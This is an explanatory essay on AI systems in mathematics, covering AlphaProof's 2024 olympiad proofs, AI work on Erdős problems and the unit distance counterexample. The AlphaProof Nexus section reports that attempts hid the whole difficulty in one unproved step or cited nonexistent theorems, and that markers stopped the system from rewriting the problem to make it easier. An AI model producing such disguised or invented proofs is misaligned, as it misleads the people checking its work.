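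AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. In problem 5, a snail must cross a grid of hidden monsters, and contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. According to the essay *AlphaProof and the IMO*, DeepMind's team took more than a day to express the problem in Lean, and AlphaProof made no progress on it. Myers later wrote a full Lean solution, which was longer than any olympiad proof then in Mathlib's archive. Lean may therefore be an awkward language for this kind of problem. That doesn't explain the failure on problem 3, about a sequence of numbers, which Myers considered easy to state in Lean. AlphaProof didn't solve it even when DeepMind let it run for an extra day.

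### The proofs of problems 2 and 6

Problem 2 is to find all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The only such pair is a = b = 1, where both sums are always 2.

The key is to consider remainders after division by ab + 1. This number shares no factor with a or b, so by a theorem of Euler's there is a number k for which aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1. If n is one less than a multiple of k, then

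a(aⁿ + b) = aⁿ⁺¹ + ab

leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, which is zero. So ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b, and in the same way it divides bⁿ + a. If the greatest common divisor settles at some number g, then ab + 1 must divide g. But when n is itself a large multiple of k, aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b. So ab + 1 divides b + 1, which is possible only if a = 1. Swapping a and b gives b = 1.

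For example, if a = 2 and b = 3, then ab + 1 is 7 and k is 6. For n = 5 the two numbers are 35 and 245, both multiples of 7, but for n = 6 they are 67 and 731, which have no common factor.

AlphaProof found the same key idea but used it in an unusual order. It first showed that a and b must both be 1 if ab + 1 divides g, and only then showed that ab + 1 does divide g. The Lean code is stranger. Floris van Doorn pointed out in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a thread on the Lean community's forum, that the proof begins with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The starting case contains the whole argument, so the induction is pointless. Evidently the penalty for extra steps did not remove all the useless ones. Kim Morrison, another forum member, thought the odd style showed that AlphaProof was more like "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than a model imitating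 human proofs.

Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five contestants solved it completely. As *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024) gives it, the problem concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers for which at least one of two equations holds, whatever x and y are. The first is

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y

and the second is the same equation with x and y swapped.

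The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single function f. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is the largest whole number less than or equal to x, gives two values, 0 when r is a whole number and −2 otherwise. The hard part is to prove that no function gives more than two.

A human solution typically begins with general facts about f. If y = x, both equations become the identity f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x). Now suppose f(a) = f(b), and set x = a and y = b. Whichever equation holds, combining it with this identity gives a = b, so f never takes the same value twice. Setting x = y = 0 then gives f(0) = 0, and setting y = −f(x) gives f(−f(x)) = −x. So f has an inverse, and the sum in question equals f(r) − f⁻¹(r). The rest of the solution proves that this difference has at most one value other than zero.

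AlphaProof took a different route. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, it applied the two equations to one combination of values after another, then eliminated every case in the long list this produced, apparently without proving anything general about f. The essay describes the solution as a grind, unlike any human solution its author had seen. This approach is unusual for such a hard problem, where a person would look for general facts to avoid so many cases.

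### Separating the search from the training

The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives AlphaProof's success rates on past problems from the IMO and from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. The table compares search alone with test-time reinforcement learning. A TPU-hour is one chip running for an hour.

| Problems | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | Test-time training, 500 TPU-days |
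|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |

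More search helped a lot in some subjects and hardly at all in others. In linear algebra, 360 times as much computing raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Test-time training then added 11 percentage points with 100 times more computing, and a longer search probably would not have produced the same gain. The evidence is not conclusive, because the supplement lists no search-only run with 50 TPU-days. In Putnam geometry, the 12-hour search did better than either version with test-time training.

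These figures don't isolate the effect of the main training, because even the two-minute search uses the fully trained network. Still, two minutes on one chip were enough to solve almost half of the IMO algebra problems, so the network must have learned a good deal beforehand. It trained on positions and tactics from human examples in Mathlib for 500 steps, then through reinforcement learning for a million steps, with 90% of the data coming from its own searches. Reinforcement learning therefore probably accounts for much of AlphaProof's skill, but measuring how much would require testing a version trained without it.

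AlphaProof's low scores in combinatorics match its contest result. Extra computing raised scores less in combinatorics than in IMO algebra and number theory. Even with 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof failed on almost four-fifths of the IMO combinatorics problems.

### Later contests

The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reported that general-purpose reasoning models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems in 2025, reaching the gold-medal standard. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose instead of Lean, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* judged all five problems significantly easier than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced the first perfect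 scores by AI models in July 2026, and that seven of the 666 human contestants also scored full marks.

Systems that use Lean improved too. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a ByteDance prover that solved 87.9% of PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean. AlphaProof had solved 56.1% with 500 TPU-days per problem.

### Contest proofs and the three criteria

AlphaProof solved the contest problems without having the official solutions, so they were a real test of its skill. Its results were not new, however, because other people already had those solutions.

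AlphaProof's design was partly new. Jason Rute, who closely follows research on automatic theorem proving, wrote on the Lean forum that its combination of autoformalised problems, search and reinforcement learning was the standard approach, carried out with a huge amount of computing. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search had already used a similar tree search. Training on variants of a single problem was more original, although Rute knew of an earlier paper that applied reinforcement learning to single proofs.

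None of the contest problems was beyond human reach. Five teenagers solved problem 6 in a single session with two other problems. The organisers choose problems that people can solve, so even a perfect score could not meet this criterion.

The theorems have little significance for other mathematics. Olympiad problems are at Level 0 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, argued on the forum that a small, well-defined list of techniques is enough to solve every IMO problem, whereas a research advance can take months or years.

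One could reply that a new proof of a known result can still be a discovery. Move 37 mattered because of the idea behind it, and a new proof can matter for the same reason. In 1977, Hillel Furstenberg gave a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains arbitrarily long evenly spaced sequences. Szemerédi had proved the theorem two years earlier, but Furstenberg's methods opened up a new field. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* says that AlphaProof sometimes finds proofs that differ from the known human ones and may be shorter.

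The reply is right in principle, but these proofs don't support it well. A new strategy should be one that people can learn and use elsewhere, as the grandmasters apparently did with some of AlphaZero's chess concepts. The key to problem 2 was already in an official solution. The proof of the 2020 inequality is short mainly because nlinarith hides the algebra. The proof of problem 6 is different, but *AlphaProof and the IMO* argues that a mathematician would not want to engage with its structure, since the proof checks cases without explaining why the theorem is true. Reinforcement learning did little to favor better proofs, because a long list of cases earns the same reward for correctness as an illuminating argument.

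Gowers had a higher opinion of at least one of the solutions. In Google DeepMind's announcement, he said it was very impressive that the program could find "a non-obvious construction like this", and that this was well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art. But he was comparing it with other programs, so his praise doesn't show that the construction was beyond a good contestant.

Even an incomprehensible proof can also be useful. Morrison pointed out that mathematicians often want to know whether a smaller statement is true before they build a larger argument on it, and a proof checked in Lean settles that. Buzzard was less optimistic about his own field, because Lean did not yet have the definitions needed to state its interesting conjectures.

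Unsolved problems are a better test of whether a system like AlphaProof can make discoveries. The day after the 2024 announcement, Myers suggested trying AI on many of them, guessing that a thousand would probably include a few with simple solutions that people had missed. Another mathematician, Will Sawin, proposed Thomas Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems, which then listed 573 open questions. DeepMind later tested a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, on open research problems.

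## Which open Erdős problems did language models solve?

Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems had grown to more than 1,200 entries by August 2026, and language models had helped settle many of them. The first successes, in October 2025, came from finding old solutions that nobody had connected with the catalogue. In January 2026, two AI systems together produced a new proof for one problem, using methods close to published ones. That spring, a model proved a 60-year-old conjecture about numbers that don't divide one another, using an idea that specialists had overlooked.

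### What "open" means in the catalogue

Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, often with a small cash prize. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom began collecting them in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved. He put the list online for his own convenience, half expecting that nobody else would use it. Where Erdős's wording was ambiguous, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the problem. In August 2025 he added a comment section, which attracted professional mathematicians and amateurs.

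A problem is marked "open" if nobody has told Bloom of a solution. It may be hard, or nobody may have tried it, or the solution may be in a paper that never mentions Erdős. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American (*Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*) that most of the problems stand alone, and that solving one doesn't necessarily have broader implications. Mathematicians therefore rarely cite solutions to the more obscure problems, so those solutions are easy to lose. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before language models played much part, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", and people had solved some of those years earlier.

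The catalogue suits language models partly because most of its problems belong to number theory, combinatorics or graph theory, where models have done better than in other fields. The problems also range from minor curiosities to central questions, so even a fairly weak system has a chance of solving something. Because they are all in one place, it is easy to run a model on hundreds of problems.

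### Ten old solutions and a paper from 1977

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, then used the model to look for more published solutions. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which they found complete solutions in the literature and ten others for which they found partial progress.

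GPT-5 found ten papers in which people had already solved Erdős problems thought to be open, but a claim soon spread that GPT-5 had solved the ten problems itself. Finding the papers was still useful, because mathematicians had been wasting time on problems that others had settled.

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, wanted a model to produce a proof of its own. In December they began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. They found that it made little progress if they told it the answer was unknown, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each solution, and repeated this until the solution seemed to work.

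On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, about sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any person. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

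Old solutions can also come from competitions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397, another apparent success for AI, had been a question on the test China used to select its 2012 olympiad team.

### Problem 728

Barreto and Price's next candidate, Problem 728, held up. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. To rule out easy examples, a and b must both stay below some fixed fraction of n. For instance, if n = 10, a = 7 and b = 5, the gap is 2, and 10! × 2! = 7,257,600 is 12 times 7! × 5! = 604,800. The new result is that the gap can be as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n.

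Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated the computer-checked proof into ordinary mathematics. The first step is to set n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that k is the gap. The question then becomes whether one binomial coefficient divides another:

C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m)

Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. In base 3, for example, 5 is written 12, and 12 + 12 = 101 involves two carries, so 3² divides C(10, 5) = 252. The number 4 is written 11 in base 3, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carries, so 3 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70. Therefore m = 4 fails for k = 2, because C(6, 2) = 15 is a multiple of 3 and so does not divide 70.

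The task is therefore to find a number m that produces enough carries in every prime base at once. For primes larger than 2k, every m does. For smaller primes, the proof considers all m between some large number M and 2M. In any base, at least a third of the digits are large enough to force a carry, so a typical m produces a number of carries that grows roughly like log M / log log M. The number needed grows only like log log M, unless one of m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. Values of m that produce too few carries or are followed by such a number are so rare that at least one m must work for every prime.

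GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, formalized it in Lean. The first proof, which Barreto announced on January 4, 2026, answered only one reading of a vaguely worded problem. The site's users agreed on what Erdős had probably meant and treated the proof as a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and Aristotle produced the new proof on January 6. People supplied the interpretation but apparently none of the mathematics. A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none this time.

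Tao called this a milestone, but added that the model had received some feedback after its first attempt and that similar results with similar proofs already existed. The closest was in a 2015 paper by Carl Pomerance, which also used Kummer's theorem and the near-random behaviour of digits. Pomerance had considered a fixed k, whereas the new proof lets k grow. On January 11, Pomerance told the site's users that modifying his argument should give a similar result, and he then wrote up a slightly stronger one.

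This is fairly strong evidence that people could have solved the problem first, because Pomerance adapted a method he had published a decade earlier. AI systems also solved Problems 729 and 401 within a few days, but Sothanaphan showed that all three results follow from a single theorem, so they represent one idea.

### Problem 1196 and random chains

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. The primes are an example, and so are the numbers with exactly two prime factors: 4, 6, 9, 10, 14 and so on. Mathematicians measure the size of a primitive set A by adding up 1/(a log a) for every number a in it, where log is the natural logarithm. Erdős proved in 1935 that this sum, called f(A), can't exceed a fixed limit.

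In 1966, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in A is at least x, then f(A) is at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as x grows. This bound can't be lowered below 1, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors give sums that approach 1 as k grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved the best previous bound for large x, about 1.399. An autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro then produced a proof of the full conjecture. Lichtman, Tao, Barreto, Price and others developed the proof further in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026).

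The central idea is a random chain of numbers, starting from 1, in which each number divides the next. If two members of A appeared in the same chain, one would divide the other, so a chain can contain at most one member of A. The probabilities that the chain visits each member of A therefore add up to at most 1. If the chain visits each number n with probability about 1/(n log n), that total is almost exactly f(A), and the conjecture follows.

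It remains to find such a chain, and it is easier to begin with one that goes down. From a number n, divide by a prime power q with probability Λ(q)/log n, where Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of the prime p. From 12, the possible steps are:

- divide by 2, with probability log 2/log 12, or about 28%
- divide by 4, also with probability log 2/log 12
- divide by 3, with probability log 3/log 12, or about 44%

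These add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The same holds for every n, since the logarithms of its prime factors add up to log n.

The next step is to reverse the chain. There is a weight w(n), with w(1) = 1, for which the following upward steps also have probabilities that add up to 1:

P(n → nq) = [w(nq)/w(n)] × Λ(q)/log(nq)

The chance that the chain visits n is then exactly w(n). To see this, suppose it is true for all smaller numbers. The chain can reach n only from some n/q, so the chance of visiting n is the sum over q of

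w(n/q) × [w(n)/w(n/q)] × Λ(q)/log n

The factor w(n/q) cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1, which leaves w(n). For large n, w(n) is very close to (1 − 2γ/log n)/(n log n), where γ is about 0.577. So f(A) is at most 1 + 2γ/log x plus smaller terms, and this proves the conjecture.

People helped produce this tidy version. Tao conjectured that a suitable weight existed, George Lowther proved it, and Sawin and Barreto independently found a formula. But the first proof and the idea of using this kind of chain came from the model's output.

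The idea also explains why earlier attempts gave a weaker result. Alexeev and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work, going back to Erdős in 1935, can be restated in terms of a chain that always removes the largest prime factor. From 12, it goes to 4, then 2, then 1. This chain gives a limit of only about 1.78, and it cannot give a better one, because the argument also covers a broader class of sets for which 1.78 is the correct limit. Choosing the factor at random, with the right probabilities, lowers the limit to 1.

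Tao and his co-authors wrote that the method "seems to have been overlooked by the prior literature". They used it to prove another conjecture from 1966, Problem 1217, for which GPT-5.4 Pro had again produced the first proof. They also proved a corrected version of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin, and found a shorter proof of Erdős's primitive set conjecture, which Lichtman had already proved. People contributed more to that proof, including the downward chain. Others have used similar methods, including Przemek Chojecki, who worked with GPT-5.4 to answer Problem 858.

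In early 2026, before the proof for Problem 1196, Daniel Litt told Scientific American that each of the earlier results had been "vastly overhyped by certain corners of the Internet". That seems a fair description of the result on Problem 728, whose proof an expert could largely reconstruct from his own earlier work, but it fits Problem 1196 much less well.

The proof has also passed several checks. Math Inc. used its AI system Gauss to write a version in Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a separate system for translating long proofs, reports another Lean version, which is 3,988 lines long. Aristotle, which had handled Problem 728, failed to translate the paper into Lean after tens of hours.

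### Gemini on 700 problems

Individual successes don't show how often a model fails. To measure this, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the catalogue listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, looks for mistakes and revises it. After the AI screened its own answers, 212 candidates remained. Human experts judged whether each one was correct and new, and concluded that 13 settled the problem.

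The number of new solutions among the 13 has fallen since an early version of the paper, which listed six. In February 2026, the team reclassified Problem 935 as an independent rediscovery, so the abstract then gave five new solutions and eight already in the literature. Later accounts, including Quanta Magazine's, give four and nine, presumably because the team reclassified another problem. Feng and colleagues also count four in their companion paper on Aletheia. Every correction has lowered the count, because a literature search can find an earlier solution but can never rule one out for certain.

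One of the four is Problem 1051. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked in 1980 whether a certain infinite sum must be irrational if the numbers in it grow fast enough. Aletheia proved that it must. Mathematicians later generalised the result in a paper that the LeanMarathon system has translated into Lean.

### How AlphaProof Nexus works

Human experts had to check 212 candidates from Aletheia to find 13 that counted. AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2026, avoids most of this work by writing its proofs in Lean. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues tested it on all 353 statements of open Erdős problems in a public Lean collection built by volunteers and researchers (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026).

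The system starts with a Lean file that states the problem and contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Markers in the file show which parts the system may change, so it can't make the task easier by rewriting the problem statement.

In the basic version, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately. Each one reasons about the problem, edits the file and runs Lean, then uses any error messages to try again. If gaps remain at the end of a round, the model adds notes about what it has learned, and the next round continues from there.

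The full version adds AlphaProof and a shared database of partial proofs, similar to AlphaEvolve's database of programs. AlphaProof tries to fill individual gaps and returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof is useful because it rules out the model's plan. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't score partial proofs the way AlphaEvolve scores its programs. Instead, the researchers had a cheaper model compare partial proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Higher-rated partial proofs are more likely to serve as starting points for new attempts.

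The full version proved nine of the 353 statements. The nine come from seven numbered problems, because two are parts of Problem 12 and two are parts of Problem 741. Two of the nine are variants of the listed problems, and Erdős did not pose one of those variants. The oldest are the two parts of Problem 12, which Erdős and Sárközy posed in 1970 and several later papers had studied.

One example is Problem 125, which concerns the set A of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and the set B of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums a + b, with a from A and b from B, make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N for every large N. The answer is no, and the proof relies on powers of 3 that lie close to powers of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85.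 They add up to 206, and any sum that uses a larger member of either set is at least 243, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. The proof uses such pairs of powers repeatedly to thin out the sums until their share comes arbitrarily close to zero.

Lean also caught some typical failures. In a sample of unsolved problems, the highest-rated attempts often moved the entire difficulty into one unproved step that restated the question. Others relied on nonexistent theorems attributed to the literature. An expert reading an ordinary-language proof could easily miss either mistake. But people still had to check that the formal statements matched the original problems. The system initially proved versions of Problems 125 and 741 that used the wrong notion of density, and the researchers had to correct them before it solved the intended ones.

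Afterwards, the researchers ran simpler versions of the system on the nine problems it had solved. The basic version, which lacked AlphaProof and the shared database, solved all nine. The full version cost between a half and a fifth as much on Problems 125 and 138, but roughly twice as much on the other four problems in the published comparison. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic version with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. The successes therefore depended mostly on a strong general model that received Lean's error messages.

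### How selection changes the success rate

| Test | Problems tried | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, including old solutions | 700 | 13 | 1.9% |
| Gemini, apparently new (abstract) | 700 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Gemini, apparently new (later count) | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full version | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic version | 9 already solved | 9 | 100% |

The result in the last row is misleading. The basic version solved every Erdős problem it tried, but the researchers gave it only problems that the full version had already solved. *h1* (2026), which describes a later theorem prover, compares that prover with AlphaProof Nexus on six of the same nine problems. This is a reasonable way to compare costs, but it is little evidence of how either system would do on a problem chosen at random.

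The rates for Gemini and AlphaProof Nexus aren't directly comparable either. The tests took place months apart with different models, and the 353 formal statements were not a random sample of the catalogue, because they included only problems that people had been able to write in Lean. In another test, AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, which suggests that the success rate depends heavily on the choice of problems.

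The cost of "a few hundred dollars" per problem covers only the problems that the system solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the solvable ones took a lot of computing. As an illustration, if each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or almost $12,000 per success. The real cost could well be higher, because the system kept working on unsolved problems for up to 3,000 rounds.

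In both systematic tests, models failed on more than 97% of the Erdős problems. Barreto and Price also tried problems in batches, and people mostly heard about the ones that worked, so the announcements alone could easily give the impression that models solve these problems routinely.

### Tao's record of AI contributions

Tao keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems. In January 2026, Tao described four kinds of contribution, from the most autonomous to the least:

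1. AI solves a problem alone, with a short and largely standard proof.
2. AI improves an existing solution, for example by completing a partial one.
3. People and AI work together on a moderately complicated new solution, with AI providing key steps.
4. People write a difficult paper by mostly traditional means and use AI for secondary tasks such as code or references.

He observed that the more the AI did by itself, the easier or less original the solution tended to be. Problem 728 fits this pattern, but Problem 1196 does not, because an autonomous run produced a proof with a new idea. The pattern held for January's models but had weakened by spring.

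By early 2026, according to Scientific American, the wiki showed that AI had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025. Most of that help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which analyses the wiki's data up to June 30, 2026, counts problems separately from records. The same problem can appear in several records, so adding them up would exaggerate the number of solved problems.

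At the end of October 2025, the catalogue listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. In August 2026, it listed 652 as open and 565 as solved. The number of solved problems had risen by about 145, but the number of open ones had fallen by only 33 because Bloom kept adding new entries. These totals include problems that people solved without AI.

### Old solutions, known methods and a new argument

The results in the ten papers that GPT-5 found, the 1977 solution to Problem 333 and most of Gemini's 13 successes do not count as new. People had already published them, so they were within human reach.

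The solution to Problem 728 is a new result, but its method is close to Pomerance's. The same seems true of many of the AlphaProof Nexus proofs, which combine known tools such as the Chinese remainder theorem with explicit constructions. Some of these combinations are sophisticated, and Problem 12 is probably harder than most, since several earlier papers had not solved it. But there is little evidence that specialists would have failed if they had spent a few months on these problems, and the solutions have had little effect on other mathematics so far. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes Problem 728 as minor.

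Problem 1196 is a much stronger example. Both the result and its central idea were new. Lichtman, a leading specialist on primitive sets, had worked on the question and reached only a bound of 1.399, so neglect doesn't explain why it stayed open so long. The result also partly meets the test of significance, since the same method settled other problems within weeks. The case that it was beyond human reach is weaker. The proof is short and uses standard ingredients, and mathematicians found several other proofs after seeing it. Somebody might well have thought of the random chain eventually, though apparently nobody had in 60 years.

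Mathematicians who work on these problems have reacted in different ways. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen of them, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because "there is no point anymore". He expects many, perhaps most, good mathematicians to use AI. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and is one of the site's most active contributors, said that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers because the ideas weren't his. He still rewrites ChatGPT's proofs and finds his versions simpler and more general.

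Bloom is worried about verification. People without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that a model wrote and checked and that no person has read or will read. Price says he can't judge the proofs he obtains, and relies on Barreto to find mathematicians who can.

Bloom was also surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models had produced most of the new results, even though the companies were interested and had stronger internal systems. But on May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

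## What did the unit distance counterexample show?

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that a carefully scaled square grid is nearly the best arrangement, and most specialists still agreed with him 80 years later. OpenAI's model proved that far better arrangements exist. The mathematicians who checked the proof agreed that it was correct and important but differed over how hard it would have been for people to find.

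### Erdős's grid and his conjecture

In an example from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, nine dots in a row form eight pairs at unit distance, and a three-by-three grid forms 12. A large square grid of n dots with unit spacing has about 2n such pairs.

Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid, so that points one unit apart are no longer next to each other. With a spacing of 1/√5, two points are one unit apart if one lies two steps across and one step up from the other, because 2² + 1² = 5. Counting all directions, each point away from the edge has eight others one unit away. In *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, Emmerich (2026) counts 1,848 unit distances among the 529 points in a square section of this grid, or about 3.5 per point. If the points are instead the centers of unit-diameter coins in their tightest packing,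 the same square gives only about 2.6 per point.

Some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², which allows 16 moves. In general, the product of t different primes, each leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4, allows 4 × 2^t moves. Each extra prime p doubles the number of moves, but it also makes the squared length p times larger, so the grid needs roughly p times as many points. The suitable primes are 5, 13, 17, 29, 37 and so on, so each doubling costs more than the last. Erdős's grids therefore give about

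n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c can be close to 0.69. As n grows, log log n grows without limit, and the exponent slowly falls towards 1.

Erdős conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. This would rule out, for example, n^1.001 pairs for arbitrarily large n. He also made the stronger conjecture that the formula for his grids, with a larger value of c, gives an upper bound for every arrangement.

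The known upper bound is much higher. Two circles meet in at most two points, so any two points share at most two neighbours at unit distance, which limits the number of unit-distance pairs to about n^(3/2). Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this to n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved the exponent since. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, gives one reason. If a parabola replaces the unit circle, 4/3 is the correct exponent, so a better bound must use a property of circles that parabolas lack.

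### Larger number systems instead of larger primes

The counterexample builds on another way of describing Erdős's grid. Treat the point (x, y) as the complex number x + yi, where i is the square root of −1. The squared length of a number w is w times its mirror image w̄, in which i becomes −i. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 factors as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). To get a number of squared length 65, take one factor from each pair:

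(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Each prime offers a choice between two factors, which is why it doubles the number of moves.

A number field is a number system made by adding roots, such as i or √3, to the ordinary fractions. In the field with both of these roots, 13 splits into four factors, which form two mirror-image pairs. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives four numbers of squared length 13 instead of two, not counting rotations such as multiplying by i. One of the new numbers is 5/2 + (3√3/2)i, whose squared length is (25 + 27)/4 = 13.

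The degree of a field is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. In a larger field, of degree 2f, a suitable prime splits into f pairs and offers 2^f choices. Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed field, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow, so doubling the number of choices no longer required a larger prime each time.

The construction can't use the whole numbers of a large field directly as points, because infinitely many of them lie in every part of the plane. To limit them, it uses their other versions. For instance, replacing √3 with −√3 turns 1 + √3 (about 2.73) into 1 − √3 (about −0.73). Each number in the field has f versions, apart from mirror images, and these become the coordinates of a point in a higher-dimensional space, where the whole numbers form a regular grid. The construction takes a finer copy of this grid, keeps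 the points whose coordinates all have length at most R, and uses the first coordinate of each as a point in the plane. No two of these points coincide, because the difference between two distinct numbers is nonzero in every version.

Suppose a number u has length 1 in every version. Adding u to a grid point moves it by one unit in every coordinate. Some points leave the allowed region, but only a small fraction do when R is large. Each point that stays inside is one unit from its shifted copy in the plane, so every such u produces many unit distances.

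The remaining step is to find enough numbers u. With t fixed primes, there are 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each pair. But in large fields the "factors" are usually ideals, which multiply like numbers but don't always correspond to actual numbers. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, h, so at least 2^(tf)/h of the choices belong to the same class. Dividing one of these by another gives an actual number α. Then α/ᾱ has length 1 in every version, and different choices give different results.

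If h is at most H^f for some constant H, there are at least (2^t/H)^f numbers u. When 2^t is larger than H, this number grows exponentially with f. The number of points grows at most exponentially. Suppose each increase of f by 1 doubles the number of moves and multiplies the number of points by 1,000. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, a set of n points would have about n^1.1 unit distances. The real figures are much less favourable, but the same reasoning gives n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero.

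The last step is to show that there is an infinite sequence of fields in which the t primes all split completely and H stays the same. The model used a theorem from the 1960s by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich about towers of fields, in which each field contains the one before. The symmetries of a tower form a group. If this group needs d generators and has fewer than d²/4 relations between them, it is infinite, so the tower never ends. Forcing a prime to split adds relations, but the d²/4 limit grows with the square of d. In the proof, t can therefore grow like d², while log H grows only slightly faster than d, so 2^t exceeds H for large enough d.

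### From 10⁻³⁸ to 0.036

The model's proof did not give a value for δ. The nine mathematicians who checked it simplified the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) and obtained a value of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin, one of the nine, soon proved in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) that δ can be much larger, at 0.014114. He reduced the loss from ideal classes and allowed primes to split only partly, which makes suitable towers easier to build.

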